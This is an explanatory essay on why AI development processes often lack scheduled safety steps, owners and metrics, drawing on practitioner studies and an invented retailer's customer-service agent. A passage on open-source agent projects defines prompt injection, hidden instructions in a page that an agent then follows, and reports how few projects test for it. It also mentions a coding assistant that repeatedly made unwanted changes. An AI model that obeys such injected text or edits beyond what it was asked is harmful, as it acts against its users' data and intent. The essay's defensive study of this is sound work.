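# When AI development processes leave out safety: improvised practice, missing metrics and incentives against safety work

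## What it means for safety to lie outside the development process

A development methodology is the agreed way a team builds its product. It covers the stages, roles, documents, review points and criteria for calling work finished. Companies that make artificial intelligence (AI) have methodologies, and many also have published safety principles, or a team with "safety" or "responsible AI" in its name. But the principles need not be part of the methodology. A company can sincerely want its products to harm nobody and still give nobody the task of looking for harm, and judge its engineers by metrics that don't measure it. Researchers in software engineering, organisational sociology and economics have written about the consequences.

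### What a methodology fixes

The IEEE Computer Society's *The Software Engineering Process* lists phases, milestones, transitions, workflows, artifacts and roles as the parts of a software life cycle. From these, an engineer knows what to do next, who has to review the result, and when she may stop.

Many software teams follow Scrum, a method that divides work into short cycles called sprints. Schwaber and Sutherland (2020), in *Scrum Guide*, use the word "developers" for everyone who does the work, including researchers, analysts and scientists. The method's official site, Scrum Guides, lists three kinds of accountability in a team: a product owner, who decides what is worth building; a Scrum master, who looks after the process; and the developers. None of these is a safety role. The team also keeps a definition of done, a written list of conditions that a piece of work must meet to count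 as finished. According to Scrum.org's explainer *What is a Definition of Done?*, the list includes every standard that a new version must meet before release. Scrum has no approval step at the end of a sprint. The team shows its work to stakeholders in a closing meeting, but may release it before then. If a safety condition is missing from the definition of done, Scrum has no other point at which to apply it unless the company adds one.

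A release gate is a point at which work may not proceed until it meets stated conditions and a named person has agreed. Such gates are familiar from product development generally. Cooper's *The Stage‐Gate Idea to Launch System* describes a series of stages, typically five, each with a gate before it at which managers check quality and decide whether to keep investing. According to the company Stage-Gate, managers at each gate choose between go, kill, hold and recycle, and apply six criteria: strategic fit, competitive advantage, market attractiveness, technical feasibility, core competencies, and financial reward against risk. The last comes closest to safety, but it concerns risk to the investment. Neither method comes with a safety criterion, though a company could quickly add one.

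### How teams build AI systems

*Software Engineering for Machine Learning* (Amershi, Begel and colleagues, 2019) is an influential account of machine-learning development by Microsoft researchers, written before the current generation of products existed. The researchers interviewed 14 of the company's software engineers, most of them in senior leadership roles, and received 551 replies to a questionnaire sent to 4,195 people. They describe a workflow of nine stages. A team decides what the model should do and what type of model suits the problem. It collects data, cleans it, and labels each record with the right answer. It selects the informative features, trains the model, and evaluates it against metrics chosen beforehand. Then it deploys the model and monitors it for errors. Teams repeat this process many times, and can return from evaluation or monitoring to any earlier stage.

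Safety is not part of any of the nine stages. The word appears once in the running text of Amershi and colleagues' paper, in an aside about research on industrial standards. The closest stages are evaluation, which may include extensive human evaluation in "critical domains", and monitoring, in which engineers watch the deployed model for mistakes. But these mistakes are failures at the task, and a model can do its task well and still hurt somebody. Amershi and colleagues report that Microsoft had issued principles on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics and had asked all teams to align their engineering with them, but they put further discussion of the principles beyond the scope of their paper.

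The study supports the narrow conclusion that experienced researchers could write a full account of how Microsoft built AI, down to the version-tagging of datasets, without needing to mention a safety step. It does not establish that Microsoft's teams did no safety work in 2019, since it covers one company, relies on volunteers' self-reports, and addressed other questions.

Parts of that workflow are now out of date, because many product teams no longer train a model from scratch. They adapt a pre-trained model, which another organisation has trained on large general datasets. Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, studied developers who work this way and still draw on the Microsoft stages to describe what they do. Agents are a newer class of product, in which a language model chooses its own next action and uses tools such as a database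 or a payment system. Ge, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*, compared the public engineering guidance of Anthropic (the developer of the Claude models), Microsoft and LangChain (which makes tools for building agents). In all three, developers choose a use case, build an agent for it, and improve the agent through evaluation and feedback. In Anthropic's version, developers weigh task outcomes, speed and cost.

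That guidance does include safeguards. Anthropic recommends trials in a sandbox, checkpoints where a human approves the next step, and conditions under which the agent must stop. Ge and colleagues identify a weakness earlier in the process, in the writing of requirements, where a team would specify what the agent must never do. All three companies largely fold that work into the "discovery" or "build" phase. Research has the same gap. Ge and colleagues sorted 355 papers by five development activities and found that requirements drew the fewest contributions and testing the most.

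Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, go through a longer process. A laboratory trains a model on an enormous amount of data, trains it further to follow instructions and carry out tasks, evaluates it, and releases it to the public and to businesses that build on it. The evaluation may include a search for dangerous capabilities, and *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have brought in outside organisations for some of it. A product team that builds on the model cannot rely on this testing alone. Deng and colleagues point out that the developers of a foundation model may never see the real-world user data that the application's developers hold, while the application's developers know little about the design decisions inside the model. For example, a laboratory can test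 its model carefully without knowing that a customer has connected it to a refund system.

### Four tests for "inside"

Writers disagree about what "safety" covers. Gao and colleagues trace the term from the engineering standard IEC 61508, where it means freedom from unacceptable risk of physical injury or damage to health, to recent writing that extends it to discrimination, misinformation and deliberate misuse, and in some cases to the collapse of society. The broad sense is more useful for a question about process, so a safety practice here means any activity meant to find, reduce or monitor ways in which a system could cause harm.

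A safety practice lies inside the development process if it has all of the following, and outside if it lacks any one of them:

1. A scheduled step. The practice has a date or a trigger in the plan, so it happens whether or not anybody feels worried that week.
2. A named owner. One person has to see that it gets done, and colleagues know who.
3. Allotted time. The plan sets aside hours for it, and nobody has to borrow them from evenings or from work promised to someone else.
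4. Power to hold back a release. A bad result, or no result, stops the launch until a person with the authority to do so decides otherwise.

Each requirement addresses a different reason that safety work gets skipped. People tend to put the work off until something alarming happens if it has no schedule, and each team member assumes someone else is doing it if it has no owner. Practitioners' most concrete complaints are about time. In several of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, people responsible for fairness or privacy testing had to work within timelines set by product teams, which left too little time for a meaningful evaluation. On holding back a release, *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from disasters in other industries, argues more generally that whether safety work changes a system depends on the authority, incentives and decision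 structures around it.

Ordinary measures of process quality can miss this last requirement. Amershi and colleagues built a maturity index by asking engineers whether their team had defined goals for an activity, did it consistently, documented it, automated it, measured it and kept improving it. A team could truthfully answer "strongly agree" to all six questions about its bias testing and still ship a product that had failed the test.

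This strict definition puts a great deal of valuable work outside the development process, because "outside" describes how the work relates to the release, regardless of its worth. A research group that studies how models represent dangerous knowledge may do more for safety in the long run than any checklist, but it will typically have no say over next month's launch.

Safety work can still happen when safety lies outside the development process. An engineer who stays late trying to trick her own product into leaking personal data is doing safety work, possibly very good work, outside that process.

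"Independent" is different again, because it concerns who does the judging. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) applies to AI a theory about how organisations come to accept departures from their own safety norms when no disaster follows. It argues that independent oversight of frontier AI has eroded and that developers now certify their own products by default. It compares this with the Boeing 737 MAX, where a congressional investigation named self-certification as a central institutional cause of the two crashes. It adds that the problem is hard to fix because people learn to evaluate frontier systems by building them, so the expertise collects inside the companies. A laboratory could meet all four requirements, and so have safety inside its process, but still have no independent check on it. An academic who publishes a damning study of a product after its launch is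 independent but outside the process.

Suppose a company hires an external auditor before each major release. The contract sets the dates, a manager is responsible for the arrangement, the budget covers it, and the head of product may not launch while a serious finding is unresolved. The auditor is part of the development process despite working for another firm. Whether the auditor is independent is much less clear. Deng and colleagues think that when a company commissions the assessment and controls its terms, the work "is not truly independent".

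An in-house review board that can advise but not block a launch is outside the development process, even if it has a chair, monthly meetings and salaried staff, and all its members are employees. Deng and colleagues found that boards of roughly this kind remain rare, and that those that exist often lack clear authority, resources or a connection to the main development work. If executives have always followed the board's advice, it may have the power to block a launch in practice. The way to check is to see what happened the last time it objected a few days before a launch date. The same check applies to a board that has a formal veto but has never used it.

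Monitoring after launch is best counted as part of the development process if someone must withdraw the product or stop the next version when the results are bad enough, even though it cannot hold back a release that has already happened. Monitoring that only feeds a dashboard is outside the process.

### Which companies the evidence describes

Most research on how safety fits into AI development concerns responsible AI, the industry's term for work on fairness, transparency, privacy, safety and accountability. The typical subject is someone at a product company who worries that a hiring tool disadvantages women or that nobody can explain a credit decision. Frontier safety deals with the most capable models and larger harms, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or a system escaping its operators' control. Far fewer researchers have studied the daily work of people in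 frontier safety.

Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 empirical studies of responsible AI in industry, with a cut-off of August 2025. Of these, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so the literature is much stronger evidence of what practitioners say than of causes. More than 120 of the studies mention that companies often give responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. Most of the studies look at predictive or traditional machine learning, and Deng and colleagues consider it unclear whether the findings on accountability, expertise and organisational dynamics apply to foundation models. They name OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind among the places that researchers still need to study.

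Some of these findings probably carry over to frontier laboratories, which also have launch dates, too few hours, and managers who can see a shipped feature more easily than an averted harm. The pressure may well be worse there. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* describes both commercial competition among a handful of laboratories and rivalry between the United States and China. The findings on who does the safety work should apply less well, because a frontier laboratory may employ people whose whole job is safety and whose managers rate them on it. The harms also differ. An investigator can count the applicants whom an unfair credit model rejected, but has no cases from which to build a measure of a catastrophe that has not yet happened.

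### A team with no safety step

In an invented example, eight people at an online furniture retailer build a customer-service agent on top of a model from a frontier laboratory. The agent answers questions, looks up orders, changes delivery addresses and pays refunds. The team works in two-week sprints. A feature is done when a colleague has reviewed the code, the automated tests pass, the agent handles a fixed set of old customer conversations at least as well as before, and the product owner has seen a demonstration.

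The retailer has a page of AI principles and two responsible AI specialists at headquarters, who answer questions by email. Nothing in the sprint requires anyone to contact them. No one on the team is responsible for checking whether a stranger could get the agent to redirect another customer's delivery or reveal the delivery address. The industry is coming to see products like this as well within the scope of safety. Gao and colleagues cite an emerging guideline, UL 3115, that expressly covers customer-service applications built on language models. But by the four tests, the team has no safety practice inside its process, and this would be true even if half its members cared deeply about safety.

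The team also has performance metrics to meet. These are numbers by which a company judges a team's or an employee's work, such as launches, active users or merged code changes. A company or product group may treat one metric as its main measure of success, called its North Star metric. Here it is the closing rate, the share of conversations that the agent closes without passing the customer to a human. The retailer's executives want cheaper customer service this year, so the head of the product group sets a target for the closing rate, and the team's manager divides it into goals for individuals. One engineer, Hanna, has half-year goals of launching automatic refunds and raising the closing rate by five percentage points.

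Twice a year, Hanna is assessed against these goals in a performance review. The details vary between companies, but commonly she writes an account of what she achieved and colleagues comment on it. Her manager then proposes a rating and defends it to other managers, most of whom have never seen her work and have only a few lines of text to go on. The rating determines her bonus. After a run of good ratings, her manager can put her up for promotion, and the people who decide will look for "impact", which is easiest to show with a launch or an improved metric. If she spends three of a sprint's ten working days on the redirected sofa, the launch of refunds will be delayed. If she then adds an identity check, some customers will fail it and ask for a human, and the closing rate will drop.

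The first causal claim about a team like this is that, without a safety step in the process, developers improvise their own safety work, so what gets checked depends on who happens to be worried, what they know and how busy they are. This would be false if teams without a safety step did about as much safety work, and about as evenly, as teams with one. The second claim is that, without a safety metric, safety work leaves the person who does it worse off, so people do less of it. Economists call the general form of this the multitask problem. This claim would be false if managers like Hanna's regularly gave credit for the three days anyway, or if engineers like Hanna spent them on the sofa regardless of the rating.

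## What developers do when the process has no safety step

While Hanna is working on refunds for the furniture retailer, she notices that the agent will change a delivery address for anyone who quotes an order number. Her team's process does not say what to do about this, so she has to improvise.

### Hanna's options

Hanna could keep a private checklist of things to try before each demonstration, such as asking for a stranger's address or claiming to be the delivery driver. The list would cover only the dangers she has already thought of. One developer told Gao and colleagues that he had ended up handling the problems he could see but not those he didn't expect. The list would also stay on Hanna's laptop, so whoever builds the agent's next feature won't run the checks.

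She could use existing tools, as developers in the same study did. They took test questions from public repositories, had a language model write more, or passed their product's output through Llama Guard, a ready-made filter for harmful text. Such tools aren't designed for the retailer's product, and a filter that looks for violent or obscene language may well let through a polite reply containing someone else's address. They can also mislead people who don't understand them. Deng and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which many practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without knowing what each one meant, then picked some to defend the model. Other developers leave the problem to their suppliers. Half of Gao and colleagues' interviewees relied on the companies that supplied their models, data or services to have dealt with such failures already.

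Hanna could email the two specialists at headquarters shortly before launch and ask for a review. This can work. One of Gao and colleagues' interviewees talks constantly with his legal and compliance teams about customer data, and stops if they say no. But by launch week Hanna's team has settled how the agent looks up orders, and adding an identity check would mean redesigning the lookup. A late review comes after the decisions that are hardest to reverse, and it happens only if somebody thinks to ask for it.

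A developer could raise a safety concern informally with her manager. Deng and colleagues cite early research in which developers found biases by chance and began fairness assessments through "water cooler conversations". An informal remark can reach someone with authority faster than a form. However, the manager doesn't have to answer, and nobody records the conversation, so the warning can be lost when the manager leaves the company.

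The developer could also do nothing, perhaps because she assumes that the laboratory that built the model has dealt with safety, or because she judges the risk to be small. She might be right. Several open-source developers told Gao and colleagues that they release their software "as is" and rarely go back to users' feedback. But a considered decision to accept a small risk looks the same afterwards as an oversight, because neither leaves a record.

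### High awareness, late action

Gao and colleagues give the most detailed picture of people in Hanna's position, who build products on models that someone else has trained. They contacted 667 users of Hugging Face, the largest public library of such models, and interviewed 13 of them, along with five people from their own professional networks. Two of the 18 interviews produced nothing useful, which left 16 of about an hour each. The researchers asked developers what worried them at each stage of development and what they did about it.

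They then surveyed people in information technology through Prolific, a platform that supplies research participants. Of 130 recruits, 86 passed the checks on experience and attention. Finally, the researchers used the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near-harms from AI systems. They sorted all 874 entries it held in January 2025 by the kinds of failure the interviewees had mentioned.

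The interviews show where in the process developers act:

| Stage | Practice | Interviewees who described it (of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation and choice of model | Study what is known about the model | 5 |
| Preparation and choice of model | Look through the contents of datasets | 3 |
| Preparation and choice of model | Work out who the users are and what is sensitive for them | 3 |
| Development and testing | Build a dataset for testing failures | 10 |
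| Development and testing | Test for failures | 14 |
| Development and testing | Refine the model or system repeatedly | 11 |
| Deployment and maintenance | Monitor what goes in and comes out | 7 |
| Deployment and maintenance | Collect users' feedback on failures | 9 |

Nearly all developers test, but few start by asking what could go wrong or for whom. Yet awareness of such risks was very high among survey respondents. Ninety-seven per cent rated the contents of fine-tuning data (the smaller dataset a team uses to adapt a model to its own task) as very or extremely important. Even the lowest-scoring concern, irresponsible or unintended use by customers, averaged 4.21 out of 5.

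Gao and colleagues conclude that developers know about the risks but do too little early on. That is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it looks from the numbers. The survey asked only about practices that at least half of the interviewees had mentioned, so it has no figures for the preparation stage. The evidence that developers do too little at that stage therefore comes from what 16 people brought up in interviews. Nine of them described improving or cleaning their datasets during development, so some dealt with the same worry later. It is also easy to rate a risk as important, since few people would tell a researcher that leaking private data doesn't matter.

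The surveyed developers gave more priority to testing for bad model behaviour than to testing for misuse. On a scale from 1 (never) to 4 (a critical priority), they rated the two at 3.22 and 2.94, a statistically significant difference. Twenty-seven per cent gave testing for misuse a low priority. However, irresponsible or unintended use featured in 30.9 per cent of the recorded incidents and malicious use in 27.7 per cent, with some incidents in both groups. The most common problem was an unreliable model, at 50.3 per cent. A developer who tests a product by trying it out will naturally find its wrong answers. Misuse is harder to find this way, because she has to imagine a customer whose aims differ from her own.

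These percentages don't measure how often AI products fail, because the database contains no products that worked. The interviewees also didn't build the systems in the database. About a fifth of the incidents involved safety-critical systems such as self-driving cars, roughly twice the share among the survey respondents' projects.

### Watching developers instead of asking them

People may describe their habits as better than they are, so it helps to watch them work. In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional software engineers about security and then watched 14 of them program with an AI coding assistant. Each engineer chose from three tasks: letting users update their profiles, setting up a new project, and fixing a fault that mixed up different users' files. Every task raised a security question, but the instructions did not mention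 security, so the setting resembled a process with no safety step.

According to the paper's main account, none of the 14 engineers included a security requirement in their first request to the assistant, though one passage implies that two did. Most had just spent part of an hour talking about security, which should have made them more careful than usual. Only two caught a problem that the instructions hadn't mentioned. One saw that the new code took the user's identity from the request, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile. Hanna's agent had a very similar flaw. The other engineer finished his fix and asked the assistant whether any security concerns remained, and it raised a kind of attack he hadn't considered. The remaining 12 either didn't review the code for security or were satisfied with code that still had weaknesses.

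The engineers had worked out their own habits for managing the risk. One had taken away his assistant's permission to write files after it repeatedly made changes he didn't want. Another set rules for the assistant in a configuration file before starting. Others used long request templates or insisted on approving each change separately. Bappy and colleagues found that these habits helped where people applied them, but that neither the tools nor the employers supported them.

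Bappy and colleagues also report that experience did not predict who would catch a problem. That finding deserves little weight, because only two of the 14 participants succeeded and the study could hardly have detected a pattern. The participants had at most five years' experience, and all used the same assistant, which ran a Google model from 2025. One said he would not have accepted the same code in his job.

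The study had no comparison group whose instructions included security, so it can't show that a safety step would have changed the result. An experiment by Serafini and colleagues, summarised by Bappy and colleagues, comes closer. It gave developers manipulated ChatGPT answers containing insecure code. Many developers trusted the answers, but fewer used the insecure code when they also received security prompts and guidelines. The setting was artificial, but the result suggests that telling people to check at the right moment helps.

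Improvised work can also have lasting results. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) examined 157 open-source projects for building or running AI agents. Each had at least 100 stars, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark, in May 2026. The researchers read each project's code, documentation, settings and tests, and recorded where an agent could act, what limited it, and what the developers had tested.

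Ordinary software tests appeared in 137 of the projects (87.3 per cent), and tests aimed at security or safety appeared in 95 (60.5 per cent). The second figure suggests that some safety work continues without a common industry process. Once added to a project, a safety test is much easier to share and preserve than Hanna's private list, because other developers can find, run and improve it, and it stays in the project when the developer who added it leaves.

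Coverage was uneven, though. Only eight projects, or 5.1 per cent, contained tests for prompt injection or similar attacks. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or document so that an agent reading it will follow them. Among the projects where Dai and colleagues judged that untrusted text could lead an agent to act, 97.8 per cent had no such test. Projects also often guarded one route to a powerful action and left another less protected. Of the 148 projects in which an agent could run commands on the host computer, 137 had some form of approval or authorisation, but only 103 confined the commands to a sandbox.

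Dai and colleagues counted what was visible in the projects but didn't check whether the protections worked or measure how consistently different reviewers classified the same material. Some projects come from large companies, which may test their agents elsewhere, and a public repository doesn't show whether a failed test would stop a release. The figures are best read as a record of which dangers developers test for in public, most often ordinary bugs and least often an attacker who writes to the agent.

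### A shift towards formal practice

Improvisation may not be a permanent condition of AI development. Deng and colleagues' review of 161 studies suggests that studies from different years differ. The reviewers began with 45 papers they already knew, searched four computer-science databases, and looked through the first 300 results of each query in databases that cover other disciplines. They then followed citations in both directions until they found no new papers. Two of them annotated each paper's methods and findings, and the whole group identified the themes.

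The older studies describe responsible AI work as improvised and usually started by one committed person. Many practitioners had done no fairness testing, and others did some after a public embarrassment. One 2019 study found organisations instructing staff to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" instead of looking for harmful bias. People who needed to explain a model's decisions made up their own methods. Documentation was patchy or missing.

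From 2023 on, the studies more often describe regular procedures. Fairness specialists report dedicated testing pipelines, and some teams consider bias while they are still deciding what problem the model should solve. German practitioners describe formal requirements for explaining a model's decisions. In a few companies, good documentation counts towards people's performance indicators. Several recent studies report that leading firms check AI products against risk thresholds before deployment, which is the closest practice to a release gate in the review.

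Even so, much remains ad hoc. Documentation standards differ between teams in the same company, and often nobody is sure who is responsible for the documentation. Product teams mostly involve users only after settling the main features. In finance, human resources and healthcare, organisations often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely provided systematic support or people with the right skills, so the testing stayed improvised. A requirement that no one has time to carry out may satisfy a regulator, but by the four tests it is still outside the process.

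Startups are in a harder position than large technology companies. In a 2021 study that Deng and colleagues cite, people at small businesses and startups accepted that they should check their models for bias, but the pressure to survive made this hard to do. A firm with eight employees can't have a responsible AI team, and Deng and colleagues treat how such a firm could assign responsibility for safety as an open question.

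The shift after 2023 is probably real, since it appears in studies of several activities and countries, but its size is uncertain. Researchers in 2024 usually interviewed different people from those interviewed in 2019. They could also recruit from a growing number of responsible AI specialists, who are more likely than ordinary developers to describe a formal process. One study did interview the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. The practitioners thought ethics had come to matter more, but that doesn't necessarily mean anyone's practice had changed.

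Only nine of the reviewed papers included participants from Asia, and the review gives incompatible figures for the share that included Americans (about 80 per cent in one place and 38 per cent in another). All the reviewers have published work that meets the inclusion criteria, so they have expertise but are partly assessing their own field.

### Costs to the company

When safety work depends on individuals, customers' protection varies between teams for no good reason. Gao and colleagues interviewed one developer whose company requires staff to encrypt datasets before transferring them. Another, on a small team, relied on a spoken agreement that nobody would take devices holding sensitive data out of the office. Safety testing also varied: some developers asked the model a few randomly chosen questions and read the answers, while others combined automated scoring with human assessment.

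A manager who hears that sentence can't tell which kind of testing it refers to unless somebody has kept a record. Between 24 and 34 per cent of Gao and colleagues' survey respondents gave documentation a low priority, depending on the type of failure. In one of the older studies in Deng and colleagues' review, practitioners had not recorded how they chose a model's input features and evaluation metrics, and their colleagues later struggled to interpret the results. In safety work, missing records also hide failures. If Hanna tries ten tricks on the agent and one succeeds, but she doesn't write it down, her successor won't know to retry it after the next change.

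The work also depends on particular people being present, informed and willing. In Bappy and colleagues' sessions, the same task with the same assistant produced a safe or an unsafe result depending on who was using it. People who take responsibility for such problems often do so on top of their official jobs, and Deng and colleagues report that practitioners and researchers widely blame understaffing for burnout. If one engineer changes teams, a company can lose most of its protection against a particular harm without noticing, because nobody knew she was providing it.

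Finally, developers discover problems late. One of Gao and colleagues' interviewees had no system for detecting failures as they happened and had to rely on users' feedback. Yet collecting that feedback was the least common practice in the survey, and 12.8 per cent of respondents never did it. A team that waits for complaints will learn only about harms that customers recognise and report. A customer whose sofa goes to the wrong address will complain, but if the agent reveals her address to a stalker, she may never find out how he got it.

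### How a workaround becomes the usual practice

The theory of the normalisation of deviance explains why people often keep improvised arrangements even after they see the weaknesses. The American sociologist Diane Vaughan developed it in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after a seal in one of its booster rockets failed. Engineers had found damage to these seals after earlier flights and had at first treated it as a warning. But the shuttle came home safely each time, and they gradually came to accept the risk.

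A group departs from a safety norm, usually for a sensible local reason such as a deadline. When no harm follows, the group takes this as evidence that the departure was safe, and its next decision starts from the lower standard. People who join later learn that standard as normal.

The group infers too much from a lack of harm. Suppose that a shortcut leads to a serious accident in one of every 200 releases on average, and that releases are independent. A team that takes the shortcut 20 times has about a 90 per cent chance (0.995^20) of seeing no accident. Its clean record therefore does little to distinguish the shortcut from a perfectly safe one.

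The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant shows how people can dismiss a warning sign they have grown used to. A valve in the reactor's cooling system had been leaking for some time, so the operators were used to high temperatures in the pipe leading from it. When a relief valve stuck open on the morning of the accident, the temperature in that pipe rose, and the operators attributed the reading to the familiar leak. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours, and part of the reactor's core melted.

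The theory applies at the retailer with a complication, because a team whose process has no safety step breaks no rule of that process when it skips safety work. It departs instead from the company's page of principles, or from its own first sense that something is wrong. Suppose Hanna emails the specialists before the first launch, they don't reply in time, and the team goes ahead. The team feels uncomfortable, but nothing bad happens, and the second launch goes the same way with less discomfort. By the fifth, a new colleague learns that the procedure is to send an email and launch without waiting for a reply.

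*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* applies Vaughan's theory to the whole AI industry, with the Boeing 737 MAX as a parallel. However, we know about Challenger, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX because they ended in disaster. Investigators who work backwards from a disaster will find tolerated departures from the rules, but they would probably also find them in many organisations that never had a disaster. We therefore can't work out from these cases, or from the AI Incident Database, how often a tolerated shortcut leads to catastrophe.

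The objection is a good reason not to use the theory to make predictions. The theory can still explain why workarounds persist, because that explanation depends only on the fact that a short record without incidents reveals little. The explanation holds whether or not the workaround is dangerous. Some safety rules are excessive, and people who quietly ignore them may have correctly learned that they are unnecessary. A team can tell whether a workaround is safe only by testing it deliberately, for example by asking a colleague to try to steal a delivery before deciding that an identity check is unnecessary.

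However, Deng and colleagues report that responsible AI practice became more formal over time, which suggests that departures do not always become normal. They find that regulation, and even the expectation of it, pushed companies in that direction. Outside pressure can therefore reverse a drift towards lower standards. The drift is likely to be strongest where that pressure is weakest, as in a small firm whose product no regulator has looked at.

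### The case for improvisation

Researchers in resilience engineering, a school of thought about safety in complex work, object to treating improvisation as a defect. Erik Hollnagel, one of its founders, argues that written procedures never fully match the conditions in which people work. Staff may be short of time, equipment may behave unexpectedly, or two instructions may conflict. Work usually goes well because people adjust to these conditions, though the same adjustments occasionally contribute to an accident. On this view, a company that studies only its failures and responds to each with another rule may remove the flexibility that kept it safe.

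Some of the evidence about AI developers fits this well. The engineer who asked his coding assistant about remaining dangers was not following a procedure, and he found a problem that a fixed checklist might have missed. New kinds of attack on AI agents appear faster than companies revise their processes. Formal steps also fail in the way Hollnagel's argument would predict. Practitioners in several studies reviewed by Deng and colleagues feared that, without enough time and staff, their reviews would become box-ticking.

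But the argument applies much better to people who adapt a procedure they know than to people who have none. A nurse who changes the order of the steps in a routine has trained in it and knows what each step is for. Her colleagues know it too, and can ask why she departed from it. The better-organised AI teams do something similar. In a 2024 study cited by Deng and colleagues, data scientists and product managers rewrote items on fairness checklists to suit their own products and tools. If one of them deletes an item, a colleague can compare the two versions and object.

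The retailer has no procedure for checking who is asking to change an address, so Hanna can't depart from one, and no colleague will notice if she forgets the question altogether. The 12 engineers who missed the security problems in Bappy and colleagues' sessions were following instructions that left security out, rather than skilfully adjusting a rule to local conditions.

Adjustment also needs feedback. The nurse can usually see within minutes or hours how her patient is doing and adjust her care. Hanna's team can track its closing rate daily, but nobody counts how many strangers have redirected a delivery. If her team adapts to the information it has, it will get steadily better at closing conversations.

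## Why development teams often have no safety metric

A safety metric is a number meant to track how likely or severe harm from a system is, or how well people are doing safety work. The furniture retailer's closing rate isn't a safety metric, because it still goes up when the agent sends a sofa to a stranger's address and ends the conversation politely.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a paper on human oversight of AI systems, describes air services that treat the number and severity of safety incidents as their primary measure and late arrivals as a secondary one. Staff also log errors by the AI system that cause no incident. A company can evidently run its operations by a safety metric. But air services also answer to regulators who track incident rates per flight operation, while no regulator tracks how many of the retailer's sofas go missing.

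### What a safety metric can measure

People use the term for numbers that measure four different things:

| What the number measures | Example at the retailer | What a good figure leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that has occurred | Deliveries that strangers redirected last month | Harm that nobody reported or that hasn't happened yet |
| The system's behaviour in tests | Share of simulated thefts in which the agent changes the address | How often real customers try this |
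| The state of safeguards | Share of address changes that go through a working identity check | Whether the check stops a determined thief |
| Safety work done | Number of features that somebody tested for misuse before launch | Whether the testing was any good |

These figures can move independently. A team may test every feature for misuse, yet most attempts to trick its agent may still succeed. It may also have no thefts on record only because nobody has tried to steal anything yet. If a company publishes the number of safety reviews it held last year, readers learn how much reviewing it did but can't work out how much harm its products caused.

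*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) proposes two kinds of indicator for developers of frontier models. Key risk indicators track sources of risk, mainly the model's capabilities, but also outside signs such as growing use of language models in cybercrime. Key control indicators track whether safeguards keep the remaining risk below the level the developer has decided to tolerate. The developer sets thresholds for both in advance, and crossing one triggers a response.

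### Leading and lagging indicators

Safety engineers also distinguish lagging indicators, which count harm that has happened, from leading indicators, which measure the conditions and work that come before harm. *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), a guide for chemical plants from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, recommends one of each for every critical safeguard and calls the combination "dual assurance". If the retailer had an identity check, the leading indicator could be a weekly test of whether the check still refuses a wrong answer, and the lagging indicator could be the number of strangers who got past it.

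HSE's lagging indicators include near misses that expose a failed safeguard, even if no one suffers a loss. For example, if a customer notices the changed address and phones in time to stop the van, she still gets her sofa, but the team learns that the agent followed a stranger's instructions.

HSE wants companies to rely less on failure data because safeguards deteriorate over time, and whether a failure has minor or catastrophic results is often a matter of chance. After major accidents, senior managers are frequently surprised to learn that a safeguard they trusted had stopped working.

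A metric for one kind of harm can also be a poor guide to another. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, warns that a plant's lost-time injury rate, which counts injuries that keep people off work, doesn't show whether a dangerous problem is developing in the process itself. The retailer would make the same mistake if it judged its agent by total complaints, because the many complaints about late sofas would hide the few about stolen ones.

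Leading indicators don't reliably predict accidents either, as IChemE points out. *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (2026) compared two proposed early-warning indicators for organisations that run many AI agents with the rate of incidents a month later, in a scenario with no governance. On the correlation scale, 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The correlations were about 0.43 for a small organisation, about 0.6 for a medium-sized one and about −0.47 for a large one, where higher readings went with fewer incidents. The paper's explanation is that incidents at the large organisation levelled off while the indicators kept rising. A team therefore needs to check a leading indicator against actual harm before relying on it, which requires the harm data that Hanna's team doesn't have.

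### Why harm is hard to count

Recorded harm is rare. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites Stanford AI Index counts of 149 AI incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. It calls such figures severe underestimates, because companies have commercial reasons not to disclose incidents and the law requires reports only above a high threshold. Even so, with a few hundred reports a year across all the world's AI products, nearly every team has a count of zero. The increase doesn't show that products have become more dangerous, since many more people were using AI in 2025 than in 2023.

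Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that many of the most consequential failures are plausible enough for users and organisations to overlook. For example, the retailer's agent might wrongly tell a customer that she has no right to a refund. If she believes it and leaves, the team records the conversation as closed. They also think such failures build up over time and across several parts of a system, and weaken people's ability to catch mistakes. Their paper is a perspective piece with no new data. It makes a good case that such failures can escape measurement but doesn't establish how common they are.

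Other harm shows up later, or only in someone else's records. A thief who gets a customer's address from the agent may use it months afterwards to open a credit account in her name. Her bank will see the fraud, but the retailer probably won't, and neither company could easily trace it back to the chat with the agent.

Prevented harm is even harder to count. Suppose Hanna adds an identity check that stops ten thieves in a month from changing an address. If the thieves then ask for a human, the team's dashboard shows ten failures to close, just as it would for ten honest customers who had forgotten their passwords. To measure how many thefts the check prevented, the team would have to compare customers who have it with customers who don't, which means knowingly leaving some customers exposed. The team could get a rough idea by logging refusals and following up on a sample, but someone would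 need time to do it.

### From missing metrics to unconnected ones

The best-known evidence that practitioners lack suitable metrics predates current AI products. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) draws on interviews in late 2019 with 26 people at 19 organisations who worked on responsible AI with product, policy or legal teams. Most said one of their biggest challenges was the lack of metrics that capture their work's true impact. They often had to report their results in the product teams' standard metrics, such as clicks, new users and churn (the share of customers who leave), even where those didn't fit. Some thought misleading metrics were a bigger threat than missing ones.

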